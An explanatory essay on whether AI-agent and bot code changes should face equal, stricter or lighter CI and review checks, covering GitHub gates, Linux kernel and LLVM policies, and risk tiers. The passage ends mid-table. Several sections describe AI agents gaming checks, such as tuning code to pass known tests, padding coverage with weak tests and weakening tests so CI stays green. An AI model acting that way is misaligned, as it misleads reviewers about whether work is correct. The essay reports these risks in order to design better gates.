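# Continuous-Integration Checks for AI-Generated Code Changes: Equal Rules and Privileged Exceptions

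## How a software change is checked before it takes effect

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of frequently merging changes into a shared codebase and running automated builds and tests on each one. Many software teams pair it with review, in which someone other than the author reads and accepts each change before it is merged. Both practices developed when people wrote nearly all code. In September 2026, AI agents started more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, up from 17% in March (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*).

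Teams now have to decide whether changes from AI agents and maintenance bots should go through the same checks as changes from people, stricter ones, or lighter ones. The decision depends largely on what each check can detect.

### From edit to rollback

All of the checks depend on version control, which Google engineers describe in a book chapter as a map from a file name, a time and a branch to the contents of the file. A branch is a parallel line of work, and teams agree that one branch, usually called main or trunk, holds the true current version. A developer edits a copy on another branch and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes. At this point the only safeguards are the developer's own care and any tests they choose to run.

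The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those commits into the main branch. The pull request shows the diff (the lines the change would add and remove) and gives people a place to discuss the change. It doesn't block the merge unless the team attaches conditions.

Opening a pull request normally starts the CI system. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari) lists the usual work: running automated tests, checking that existing features still work, scanning for security holes and verifying that the new code fits the rest of the project. The team marks some of these checks as required, and those must pass before the change can be merged.

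Tests find the faults that somebody thought to test for. GitHub's May 2026 guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT in *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), gives examples of what CI catches and misses. CI will catch a call to a function that does not exist, but it can easily miss an off-by-one error in a paging routine, or a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches, because such code compiles and passes. A change can also weaken the tests themselves, by deleting a failing test or adding a shell command that always reports success, and CI will still show a green tick.

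The next step is approval by a reviewer, who can ask whether the change should be made at all and whether it repeats a mistake from an old incident that no test covers. According to GitHub's guide, human reviewers are valuable because they know the system's history and operating constraints that lie outside the code. But a reviewer sees mainly the diff, and the result of the review depends on how closely they read it.

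Merging can introduce a fault that neither the tests nor the reviewer could have caught beforehand. For example, if one pull request renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, each passes on its own, but the build breaks when both are merged.

Deployment puts the merged code into use, often in stages. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic's team for Claude Code, its coding agent, usually gives new behaviour to the company's employees first, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release). The team then releases it to a "latest" channel and after that to a "stable" one. Staged deployment reveals failures that appear only in real use, but it exposes some users to them.

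If a fault gets through, the team can switch off the flag or roll back to the earlier version. Google's engineers observe that organisations releasing many times a day often find it easier to add a fix and deploy again. These measures repair the code, but they don't restore deleted customer records or make a leaked password secret again, so relying on recovery is much easier to justify for some changes than for others.

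### How a platform enforces a gate

A gate is a condition that the platform itself enforces. Many other checks are only advisory. For example, GitHub introduced an option in *Copilot code review* that lets a team run an automatic AI review on every pull request without making it a condition of merging, and the author can ignore its findings. Gates on GitHub come from branch protection, which is a set of rules attached to a named branch, or from a newer form called a ruleset.

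Under GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check is satisfied if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a test that never ran can satisfy the rule. Any person or integration with write permission can also set the status of any check. A program with write access could therefore mark its own test as passed, unless the team has named one app as the only accepted source for that result. GitHub can also block a merge when test coverage (the share of the code that the tests exercise) falls below a set level or drops by more than a set number of points. This rule, described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, is a partial defence against weakened tests and is still in public preview.

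Approvals need a similar precaution, because an author could otherwise get one version approved and merge another. GitHub records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves it, and a team can have GitHub dismiss the approval whenever the diff changes. GitHub recommends this setting to teams that worry about unapproved content being added to an approved pull request. A looser option, for long reviews with many participants, keeps the old approvals and requires only that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest push.

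A team can also specify who must approve a change. A code owners file lists the people or teams responsible for parts of the code, and the platform can block a merge until an owner of the affected files approves it. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one owner's approval is enough even if the file lists several. The platform uses the copy of the file on the target branch, so editing the file in a pull request doesn't change who must review that pull request. Once merged, the edit does affect who reviews later ones, so GitHub advises assigning an owner to the owners file too. Google enforces a similar rule when code is committed, using OWNERS files at every level of its shared repository.

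A merge queue tests changes together to catch those that break only in combination. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes an example with two pull requests. The queue builds one temporary branch from main plus the first change and another from main plus both changes, then waits for test results on each. If both branches pass, both changes are merged. If the first fails, the queue removes the first change, rebuilds the second branch from main plus only the second change, and tests it again. This process catches the renamed function in the earlier example, provided a test or build step exercises the call.

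All of these gates are weaker against administrators than against ordinary contributors. By default, branch protection on GitHub does not apply to people with admin permission. A team can extend the rules to them, but an administrator can still edit or delete a ruleset, or list people or apps that may bypass it.

### Why the author may not approve

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person can both make a change and authorise it. The rule is much older than software. For example, a clerk who writes cheques should not also sign them. In code, it serves two purposes that people tend to treat as one.

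A second person reviews a code change to guard against error and fraud. Programmers read what they meant to write, and a second reader does not share the assumption that produced the mistake. A dishonest employee, or a thief with a stolen password, should also need a second person's cooperation before harmful code goes live. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* covers both risks, since buggy code may be added after the approval, or an attacker may wait until just before the merge to add a dangerous edit.

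A reviewer has to read and understand a change to protect against error, but even a careless approval gives some protection against fraud, because the attacker still has to deceive a second person or control a second account. Both protections assume that two accounts belong to two people, which used to be a safe assumption.

That assumption is weakening. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, and new commits cancel the AI's approval as they would a person's. GitHub did not state in the announcement whether Copilot may approve changes written by Copilot's own coding agent.

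### Three kinds of author

Teams designed these rules for human authors, who remember the last outage, bear some responsibility for the next one and can explain their changes.

A maintenance bot makes routine changes by fixed rules. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, looks for newer versions of the outside packages that a project depends on and opens a pull request to adopt them. Automated changes predate today's coding agents. An earlier account by Google's engineers put their repository's traffic at 60,000 to 70,000 commits per working day from people and semi-automated processes together. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted pull requests by account over thirty days in spring 2026 and found about 403,000 from Dependabot and 89,000 from Copilot. This count misses every agent that works through a developer's own login, so it is a poor measure of how much code agents write.

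A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on GitHub, distinguishes agents from earlier AI assistants by the size of the task and the degree of autonomy. An assistant completes a line or block of code, while an agent can take a bug report and return a whole pull request. GitLab, which sells tools for managing agents, points out in *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) that a person accepts or rejects each code completion as it appears, but that this step can disappear with an agent.

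In practice, much code is written by both a person and an AI. In early 2026, DX, a company that measures developer productivity, surveyed developers at more than 500 organisations, who estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code on average. Because these are developers' own estimates, the figure is only a rough guide. Better measurement is difficult because, as *Agentic Much?* points out, agents often leave traces, such as an entry in the author or co-author field, but code completion inside an editor leaves none.

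### One dependency update, three authors

A one-line change might move a web application from version 4.2.1 of an external library to version 4.2.2. Under the team's single rule for everybody, the tests must pass and one account other than the author's must approve the current diff.

Suppose a developer, Maya, makes the edit. GitHub does not let her approve her own pull request, so a colleague approves it. The platform records her account, the diff, the test results and the colleague's approval, but not whether Maya typed the line or accepted a suggestion. If the team does not require signed commits, the author's name on the commit is unverified. A blogger at safnet (2025) demonstrated this by forging a commit in Copilot's name.

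If Dependabot submits the same line, the bot's account is the author, and nobody has asked for that particular update. Any colleague, including Maya, can give the required approval, so one person has looked at the change instead of two. If an administrator has turned on Copilot approvals and automatic merging, the change could be merged without anyone looking at it.

In the third version, Maya assigns the task to Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub names Copilot as the author and Maya as the co-author, signs the commit so that others can verify its origin, and links to the agent's session log in the commit message. Maya's approval does not count because she requested the work, and the agent can neither approve nor merge. By default, the CI workflows also wait until someone with write access looks at the code and allows them to run. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor here because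 workflows may have access to passwords and tokens. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this wait through a setting announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

| | Maya | Dependabot | Copilot's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author on record | Maya | the bot | Copilot, with Maya as co-author |
| People the rule involves | two | one | two |
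| Record of how the edit came about | her commit message | the bot's settings | a linked session log |
| Whether the approver read anything | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

The same rule therefore leads to different amounts of human attention, and the bot gets the least. The agent leaves the fullest record of the three, but only because Maya used GitHub's hosted version. If she had run an agent on her laptop under her own login, the record could look exactly like the first column. Even with the hosted version, the agent's role is easy to miss, because since June 2026 a search for Maya's pull requests has listed the ones Copilot opened for her together with her own. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) describes this change.

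In all three versions, the diff omits the most important information, which is the dependency's new code. The reviewer sees one line with a new version number, but that change can bring in thousands of lines written by strangers. Automated scanning helps with known dangers. GitHub's agent compares new dependencies with a database of malware warnings, and Dependabot gained alerts for known malicious versions of npm (JavaScript) packages in March 2026, according to GitHub (2026). A malicious release that nobody has reported yet would get through all three routes.

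### Equal, stricter or lighter

Equal rules would require every change to pass the same checks, no matter who or what wrote it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* leans this way, saying that Copilot's pull requests "deserve the same thorough review as any contribution". As the dependency update shows, a team that wants equal rules still has to decide whether that means the same settings or the same number of people reading each change.

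Stricter checks for AI-generated changes would add requirements to the usual ones, such as a second reviewer, a narrower set of files that an agent may edit, or the pause that GitHub already places before an agent's tests run. Supporters of stricter checks have to show that a change's origin predicts its risk and that teams can identify that origin.

Under lighter or later checks, people would review some automated changes less closely, or review them after the merge. The Claude Code team does this for part of its code. A classifier sorts each change by risk, and a change in the lowest tier, such as an edit to documentation, can merge without human approval once it passes the automated reviews and security checks, as @IT reports. The sorting depends on how much damage the change could do and how quickly the team could undo it, and hardly at all on who wrote it.

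## The cases for equal and for stricter checks on AI-generated changes

Proponents of equal checks argue that harm comes from the content of a change, so a gate should examine the content and ignore the author. If a billing page shows invoices without first checking who is requesting them, it leaks customers' data, and the customers are harmed just as much whether a developer or an agent forgot the check. Proponents also argue that nobody can reliably establish who or what wrote a change, that stricter rules for admitted AI use give authors a reason not to admit it, and that auditors can verify one rule more easily than two.

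### Content and origin

The Linux kernel comes close to working on this principle. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote in July 2026 that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use" (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). In October, replying to a colleague who wanted clearer expectations about AI use, he sarcastically proposed that kernel developers give up compilers and write in assembler to prove that they understand the machine. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports the exchange and the principle behind his sarcasm, that contributors must understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use.

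Under *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy page in the Linux kernel documentation, AI tools follow the standard development process. Only a human may add the Signed-off-by line, with which a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

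LLVM, a project that develops compilers and related tools, has a similar policy. Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must read everything a language model produced before they ask anyone else to review it. The contributor is always considered the author, is responsible for the work, and should be able to discuss it during review.

Both the kernel and LLVM policies set some extra rules for AI. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug in the kernel must try to reproduce it, write and verify a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. It may never send anything to the maintainers itself. LLVM bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. It also bars the use of AI on issues labelled "good first issue", because newcomers learn on those. But these extra rules apply while somebody is preparing a change. Once a person submits it, the code has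 to meet the same standard as any other.

Copyright is one clear exception to the claim that only content matters. One contributor could write the same lines that another copied from a program whose licence forbids it, and no test would find a difference. LLVM makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code and warns them that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool does not remove the copyright.

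Some faults get past both tests and reviewers. If AI-written changes contain more of these faults than human-written ones, a gate that ignores authorship discards useful information. The claim about content therefore supports equal checks only if authorship predicts little once the tests have passed and a person has read the diff. Settling this requires comparing defects in AI and human changes, and the kernel's and LLVM's policies cite no such comparisons.

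### Authorship, concealment and audit

"Written by AI" is hard to define. Ted Ts'o, a long-standing kernel developer, pointed out that maintainers have used machine learning since 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into the kernel's long-term versions. In remarks reprinted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), he argued that if the project banned all code ever built with AI assistance, it would have to go back to the kernel of Debian 8, released in 2015. He was mocking bans, but a rule that requires a second reviewer for "AI-assisted" changes has the same problem of definition. A developer who accepted one suggested line would have to declare AI assistance, just like one who delegated the whole task.

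Even with a good definition, AI use is hard to prove. Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer at SUSE, wrote in July 2026 that the project could not enforce its labelling rule. When a maintainer confronts someone over a missing label, the person can deny using AI, and there is no definite proof, however suspicious the patch looks. Babka thought this had probably already happened in the kernel's memory-management code. He concluded that the rule then punishes people who disclose their AI use, so they obviously won't disclose it.

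In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Laurent Pinchart (2026) quoted Babka's message and disputed its conclusion. He argued that hiding AI use also carries a penalty, because kernel development depends on trust. Maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them will hold that person's patches to a higher standard or reject them outright.

Babka and Pinchart are weighing the same trade-off. Contributors who disclose AI use will certainly face some extra scrutiny, but those who conceal it will lose trust if somebody finds out. Babka thinks maintainers will seldom be able to prove anything, while Pinchart thinks the loss of trust is serious enough to deter most people anyway. Both may be right, about different contributors. Someone who has sent patches for ten years has a reputation to protect, unlike a stranger sending a first patch. A labelling rule would then get the most honest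 answers from established contributors, whom maintainers least need to watch.

Torvalds had made this point more bluntly in January, when the kernel was still drafting its rules. He wrote that people who send in "AI slop" (careless machine output) will not label it, so documentation is only for those who act in good faith. Root.cz's *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře* includes a Czech translation of the passage.

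The claim about auditing gets less attention in these debates. Suppose an auditor samples 200 merged changes at a company where every change needs one approval. The auditor only has to look up the test results and approvals in the platform's records. If AI-assisted changes need two approvals, then for every change with only one approval, the auditor must also establish that no AI took part, and the only evidence is that the author did not mention any. Even when contributors disclose AI use, the permanent history may not show it. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote in July that at least one maintainer was stripping the AI-disclosure labels out of patches before applying them.

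### Equal rules and equal protection

An auditor who finds an approval on every change can conclude only that the setting requiring approval was on. How much protection that requirement gave depends on conditions that nobody wrote into the rule, because they already held when people wrote the code.

One of these was that writing a change usually took longer than reading it, so authors could not get far ahead of reviewers. Posting a change was also a sign of commitment. LLVM's maintainers would often review whatever arrived, because the sender might become a long-term contributor. A language model does most of the author's work, but the reviewer still has to read the change. A reviewer with two hours a day and eight changes to read can spend fifteen minutes on each. If agents raise the number to twenty-four, each change gets five minutes, though the approval rule is the same and every change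 still meets it.

LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" when it takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project, a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports that nuisance contributions written with language models increased during 2025, and the project, which had previously managed without a formal policy, adopted one. The document gives no count, so this is the maintainers' impression, though they had to read the patches themselves.

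A large volume of patches is harder to manage when the code looks plausible. Clumsy structure and odd names can warn a reviewer that a programmer didn't understand the problem, but a language model can produce tidy code around a wrong idea, which the reviewer can only detect by following the logic. One participant in the July thread wrote that being able to dismiss slop quickly is what matters overall, since otherwise people can exploit the fact that generating a patch takes less effort than judging it.

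Tests also lose some of their value when an AI writes the code. A passing test is evidence of correct code only to the extent that incorrect code would have failed it. Coding agents commonly run the tests, read the failures and edit the code until everything passes. If the tests for a shipping calculator use parcels of 1, 5 and 20 kilograms, code that only lists prices for those three weights will pass, even though it can't price a 7-kilogram parcel. A person can write such code too, but usually knows that it is unfinished.

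The obvious remedy is a test that the author has not seen. The kernel's procedure for AI bug-fixing only partly provides this. The assistant should build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and use it to check the fix, or else re-run its complete analysis. This is better than no evidence, but the same assistant may have written both the reproducer and the fix. The documentation even recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning available. That probably produces better fixes, but it also means that one misunderstanding can affect the diagnosis, the test and the fix.

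The team may also have nobody who understands the generated code. A colleague who wrote a change can say which alternatives they rejected and help when it breaks six months later. Mesa, which develops graphics drivers, now requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit, following an unhappy incident mentioned in Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). LLVM discourages contributors from simply passing reviewers' comments to a model. But a signature only identifies who is responsible for the code, and doesn't show that they could explain it.

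Supporters of stricter checks draw on all of this to argue that a team must check an agent's changes more strictly just to keep the protection it already had.

### Forms of stricter check

The mildest form is a provenance label, a note that AI helped write a change. LLVM expects one on any contribution with substantial tool-generated content, for example an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message. The label's stated purpose is to make reviewing easier, not to track which parts of LLVM came from a model. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also requires contributors to disclose AI use, but it forbids them to credit an AI tool in the commit history, either as a co-author or in an "assisted-by" line, according to the news site LWN, quoted in another message in the kernel thread.

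A team can also demand more evidence for AI-generated changes. LLVM cites a pull request with a proof from Alive2 as a good example. Alive2 is a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves the meaning of a program. Most teams can't get a proof, so they are more likely to set a higher test coverage threshold. GitHub attaches its coverage rule to a branch, so the rule applies to everyone who merges there. A team that wanted a higher threshold for agents alone would have to build its own check that identifies agents' changes by author or label. Coverage is also a poor measure to tighten for agents, because an agent can easily raise it by adding tests that run many lines but verify little.

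GitHub does not count the requester's approval of a change made by its coding agent. This special rule for the agent's account mostly restores the ordinary requirement that a second person review the change. Without it, Maya could ask the agent for a change, then approve and merge it without anyone else looking at it. With it, she needs a colleague's approval, as she would if she had written the change herself. Of the limits GitHub places on the agent, the only real extra burden is the wait for a person before CI runs.

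Some open-source projects refuse all AI contributions. NetBSD, an operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and System76 has banned AI content in COSMIC, its desktop environment, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. NetBSD raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000 in the same period, which suggests its supporters do not mind the ban but is not evidence about defects. *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kant, 2025) called the policy of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, much stricter than LLVM's, although QEMU's policy has a section on exceptions. LLVM's project council has individually approved one exception so far, for a bot that maintains some of the project's build files.

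Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) claims that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI-generated contributions, but gives no count. It lists slop, copyright and licensing as the reasons, so a project may have good grounds for a ban even if AI-written code is no buggier than human-written code.

A ban depends on detection even more than a label does, but it still gives maintainers a reason to close a suspicious patch without a long argument, which may be most of its practical value. The makers of tldraw, a whiteboard tool, avoided the need to detect AI use by automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. This policy also excludes outside contributors who have never used an AI tool.

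### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The best-known case of a company setting a stricter rule for AI-generated changes is Amazon's, though it may never have been a rule. In early March 2026, a fault on Amazon's website and shopping app stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". On 10 March, its retail technology staff met to discuss several recent outages.

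The Financial Times reported on the meeting from internal emails and a briefing note, and Rogelberg (2026) relays its account in the Fortune article *‘Proceed with caution’*. The documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that the meeting would help to introduce further guardrails, including a requirement that more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* states the requirement as fact. It also quotes the briefing's explanation that engineers were using generative AI in novel ways for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

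Amazon gave Fortune a different account. It described the meeting as a regular weekly review. It said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, was not involved in these incidents, so they are separate from the AWS incident of December 2025.

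The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether the rule existed, and nothing published settles it. The newspaper had documents. Amazon knows its own rules, but it also sells AI coding tools and had a reason to play the story down. Both accounts could be partly true, though this is conjecture. A manager might have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, and an incident can be "AI-related" without involving AI-written code if an engineer followed a chatbot's bad advice, for example. Articles that cite the episode as proof that AI-written code took down Amazon's shop go beyond what either side has shown.

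The reported rule is still worth examining because other teams are likely to think of it. It would apply only when somebody declares that a change is AI-assisted, so a mid-level engineer could easily avoid waiting for a senior colleague by leaving the assistant out of the description. It would also send an unknown share of the company's changes to its most experienced people. If the worry is a high blast radius, a team could instead require senior sign-off for every change to the checkout system, whoever wrote it, using only a list of files to decide when the rule applies.

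### How the kernel's labels fared

Nearly every stricter check depends on identifying the changes it applies to, and in 2026 the Linux kernel project tried to do this by asking contributors. Its maintainers had agreed at their 2025 summit that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, offered to put this in writing without committing anyone to enforce it. Under the resulting rule, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool's name and the model version, and leaving it out might impede acceptance of the patch.

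In July 2026 Jeff Layton of Red Hat posted a patch to delete the requirement, whose text Pinchart (2026) reproduced in his reply. Layton argued that not everyone complied, that the labels were free advertising for the companies selling the models, and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, told Layton that he did not care about statistics and wanted the label as a signal, because he needed to evaluate a patch made with a model differently from one made only by a person. Stoakes (2026) agreed that labels were helpful "even if flawed and (possibly very) incomplete", and wanted contributors to add roughly how much of the patch a model had written. Hildenbrand (2026) found labels much less useful, because he could not tell whether anyone had used a model on an unlabelled patch, or how they had used it on a labelled one.

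The Linux kernel project first tried a simpler label, and by September its documentation asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM", with no product name. LWN then counted the labels in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, up to the seventh release candidate, and found them on 1,884 of 18,533 changesets, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the October summit that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Dividing LWN's figure by his would not give a rate of compliance, because LWN counted changesets and his guess was about people.

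The labels would be a weak basis for extra checks even under the made-up but cautious assumption that AI helped with only half of the 18,533 changesets, or about 9,270. If every label was accurate, the labels would have identified one AI-assisted change in five. Of the 16,649 changesets without a label, about 7,380, or 44%, would still have been AI-assisted. A maintainer who saw no label should therefore have lowered their estimate that AI had helped only from 50% to 44%, which roughly supports Hildenbrand's complaint. An extra check triggered by the label would have missed four-fifths of the AI-assisted changes, probably those from less scrupulous contributors.

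The summit agreed to drop the requirement, and Levin posted the patch to do so on 9 October. According to Linux Stans, whose account draws on LWN's report, some contributors had never read the rule and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal. The kernel's guidance for AI assistants no longer has a section on labels. A separate document on generated content still includes a weaker form of the disclosure request, and the summit suggested explaining how a patch came about in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

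This was a trial of a label that nobody had promised to enforce. Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it, but the project never tried enforcing it. Pinchart objected to removing the requirement. He argued that a written expectation is useful even if some people ignore it, since the kernel has always had contributors who cheat and has always rejected their work.

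The best evidence on his side is an incident involving Levin himself. He submitted a patch for Linux 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. The patch worked, but it slowed the kernel down, and review and testing did not catch the problem. The Tom's Hardware article reports that Torvalds acknowledged the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch was not labelled as AI-generated. This is one case, and the missing label was one of several causes. Still, Levin was an established maintainer, and a labelling rule that relies on honesty would have led him to disclose.

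Much of the disagreement goes away once a team decides what its label is for. Kroah-Hartman and Stoakes wanted labels to help them decide how to read a patch, and for that, one label in five is better than none. But if the platform requires a second approval only for labeled changes, anyone can avoid it by leaving the label off.

### Labels that come from the account

Supporters of stricter checks can reply that a team does not have to rely on contributors to disclose their use of AI, because the tools can label their own work. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops tools for the kernel community, reported in response to Corbet's July proposal that it was easy to teach an agent to record its part in a change, such as design, code generation or tests. The instruction goes into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read before they start. This would help contributors who don't know the rule and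 give Hildenbrand the information he wanted, though anyone could still delete the line.

An agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent and not to a person, is harder to remove. Copilot's hosted agent has one, so its changes are labeled from the login, and the developer doesn't have to remember to declare them.

But the account doesn't identify every AI-generated change. A change from an agent's account certainly came from an agent, but a change from Maya's account may have come from one too, as the dependency update showed. A team would have to measure how often this happens, but the fact that it happens at all limits which rules the team can attach to the account.

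Limits on the agent account's own permissions work well. A team can stop the agent from approving, merging, reading passwords or editing certain files, and a developer who wants to get around those limits has to submit the change in her own name. She then becomes the author and is responsible for the change, as the kernel and LLVM projects already ask. She may still not have read the code, which no identity scheme can fix.

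Extra delay, however, encourages developers to hide their use of agents. If changes from agents' accounts need two reviewers and changes from people's accounts need one, developers will run their agents under their own logins, and the team will lose both the session logs and the labels. GitHub's restriction on the requester's approval largely avoids this, because Maya needs one colleague's approval whether the change comes from the agent's account or her own. Hiding the agent would save her only the wait before CI. A company can also make hiding agents harder by controlling which tools and credentials its employees' machines hold. An open-source project that takes patches from strangers has no such control, which may explain why trust kept coming up in the kernel debate.

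Several kernel developers would now rather judge the contributor than the tool. At the October summit, Torvalds criticized the growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. He advised maintainers to give those patches low priority and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Babka wanted maintainers to be free to postpone anything that looked like slop to them. Such a rule doesn't require labeling changes as AI-generated, but it hurts honest beginners. Nearly 800 people contributed to the kernel for the first time in the 7.3 cycle, and LLVM relies on such newcomers for its next generation of maintainers. The rule also loses the auditing advantage that supporters claim for equal checks, because a maintainer's private opinion of who looks careless leaves no record to examine.

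## The case for lighter or later checks on automated changes

People who favour lighter checks argue that requiring human approval for every change leaves reviewers with less attention for the risky ones. A corrected spelling mistake, for example, joins the same queue as a change to how the company charges credit cards. Proponents would let a change merge without human approval when it is narrow, well tested and easy to undo, and would use the time saved to review changes where a mistake would do more harm.

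According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, Anthropic's Claude Code team regards human time as scarce, and counts both the hours people spend reviewing code and the hours they spend repairing what bad code broke. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, with no rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that somebody has to undo). If both rates go up, the team concludes that it has only moved the work elsewhere.

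Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, argued in August that "eyeballing every line of code" was never the most effective way to validate a change. He thinks developers must be able to verify a change with confidence, and that reading all of it is one of several ways to do so.

### Automatic merging before coding agents

Teams were merging some changes unread years before agents arrived. Library maintainers commonly change only the last number of a version, as from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, when they release a fix that should not affect how other programs use the library. GitHub's documentation includes a short workflow that turns on automatic merging for Dependabot updates of this type, and GitHub then merges each update as soon as the required checks pass. If the branch also requires an approval, the workflow can submit one, so a program's approval could count toward the requirement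 long before Copilot's could.

A team that does this relies on its own tests and on the library maintainers' claim that the release is minor. Neither protects much against a malicious release, so some teams wait several days before adopting any new version, hoping that someone else will find a bad one first.

Google's large-scale changes are a bigger precedent. In the book that also describes their version control, Google's engineers use the term for a single logical edit that touches too many files to merge in one step, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor. An engineer gets a committee's permission and writes a program to make the edit. An internal tool, Rosie, then splits the result into small changes by code ownership, tests each one, sends it to a reviewer and merges it separately. When Google replaced one of its own C++ pointer types with the standard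 version, engineers had to convert more than 500,000 uses. At the peak they merged over 700 changes a day, across some 15,000 files.

Google used to send each piece of a large change to the owners of the code it touched. The owners trusted the infrastructure team and tended to approve its changes without much scrutiny, so the company now asks them only where their knowledge of the code matters. The remaining pieces go to a global approver, who has approval rights over the entire repository and knows both the language and the planned edit. The approver uses pattern-matching tools to accept the pieces that look as expected and reads only the others. Having fewer approvers probably improved review in this case, because one informed person replaced many who were barely reading the changes.

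The method worked because of the type of edit and the systems Google had built to support it. A program applied one fixed transformation, so the approver could judge the pattern once and then look for exceptions. The pieces were small, and engineers could revert one without disturbing the rest. The existing tests were the right check because the edits were meant to leave the software's behaviour unchanged, so any test that passed before an edit should pass after it.

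### Which conditions a coding agent meets

A coding agent may write different diffs for the same request, so a reviewer who has approved fifty of its changes still can't be sure of the next. A team can get a fixed transformation by asking the agent for a program that makes the edit, reviewing the program and then running it, much as Google does. This works for replacing a function in 400 files, but it doesn't help with fixing a bug or adding a feature, because each such change is different and nobody wrote the existing tests with the new behaviour in mind.

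Small size is easier to arrange, since a team can refuse large pull requests, but it is a poor guide to safety. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that in the company's own use, its AI reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50 lines. The small changes therefore had more issues per line, with at least one per 100 lines compared with at most 0.75 for the large ones. Splitting a change makes each piece easier to understand and revert, but these figures don't suggest that it makes the code safer. Anthropic also describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication.

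An agent can run the full tests on every change, though it can see those tests and may have written some of them. Ease of rollback depends on the system, regardless of who wrote the change. Testing and rollback can both be very good, as in Anthropic's effort to speed up its claude.ai website in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Claude found the slow code and wrote the fixes, and that the team merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks. Claude measured progress by stable counts, such as the number of processor instructions, and a CI check failed any change that pushed the count back up. The engineers put risky changes behind nearly 200 new flags and released the riskiest to employees first. The team says that none of the changes caused a rollback or an incident that customers noticed.

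This is the company's own account, and it isn't evidence for dropping approval, because people approved all 3,000 changes. They may not have read each one closely. At five minutes each, the approvals would have taken 250 hours, or about three people working full time for the two weeks.

### Risk tiers

Agents meet these conditions for some changes and not for others, so proponents usually want to sort changes by risk. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on its blast radius. On this view, someone who writes a tool for a few users can ignore much of the advice meant for large companies.

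The Claude Code team uses three tiers, and @IT lists what falls into each.

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a flag | none, if the automated checks pass |
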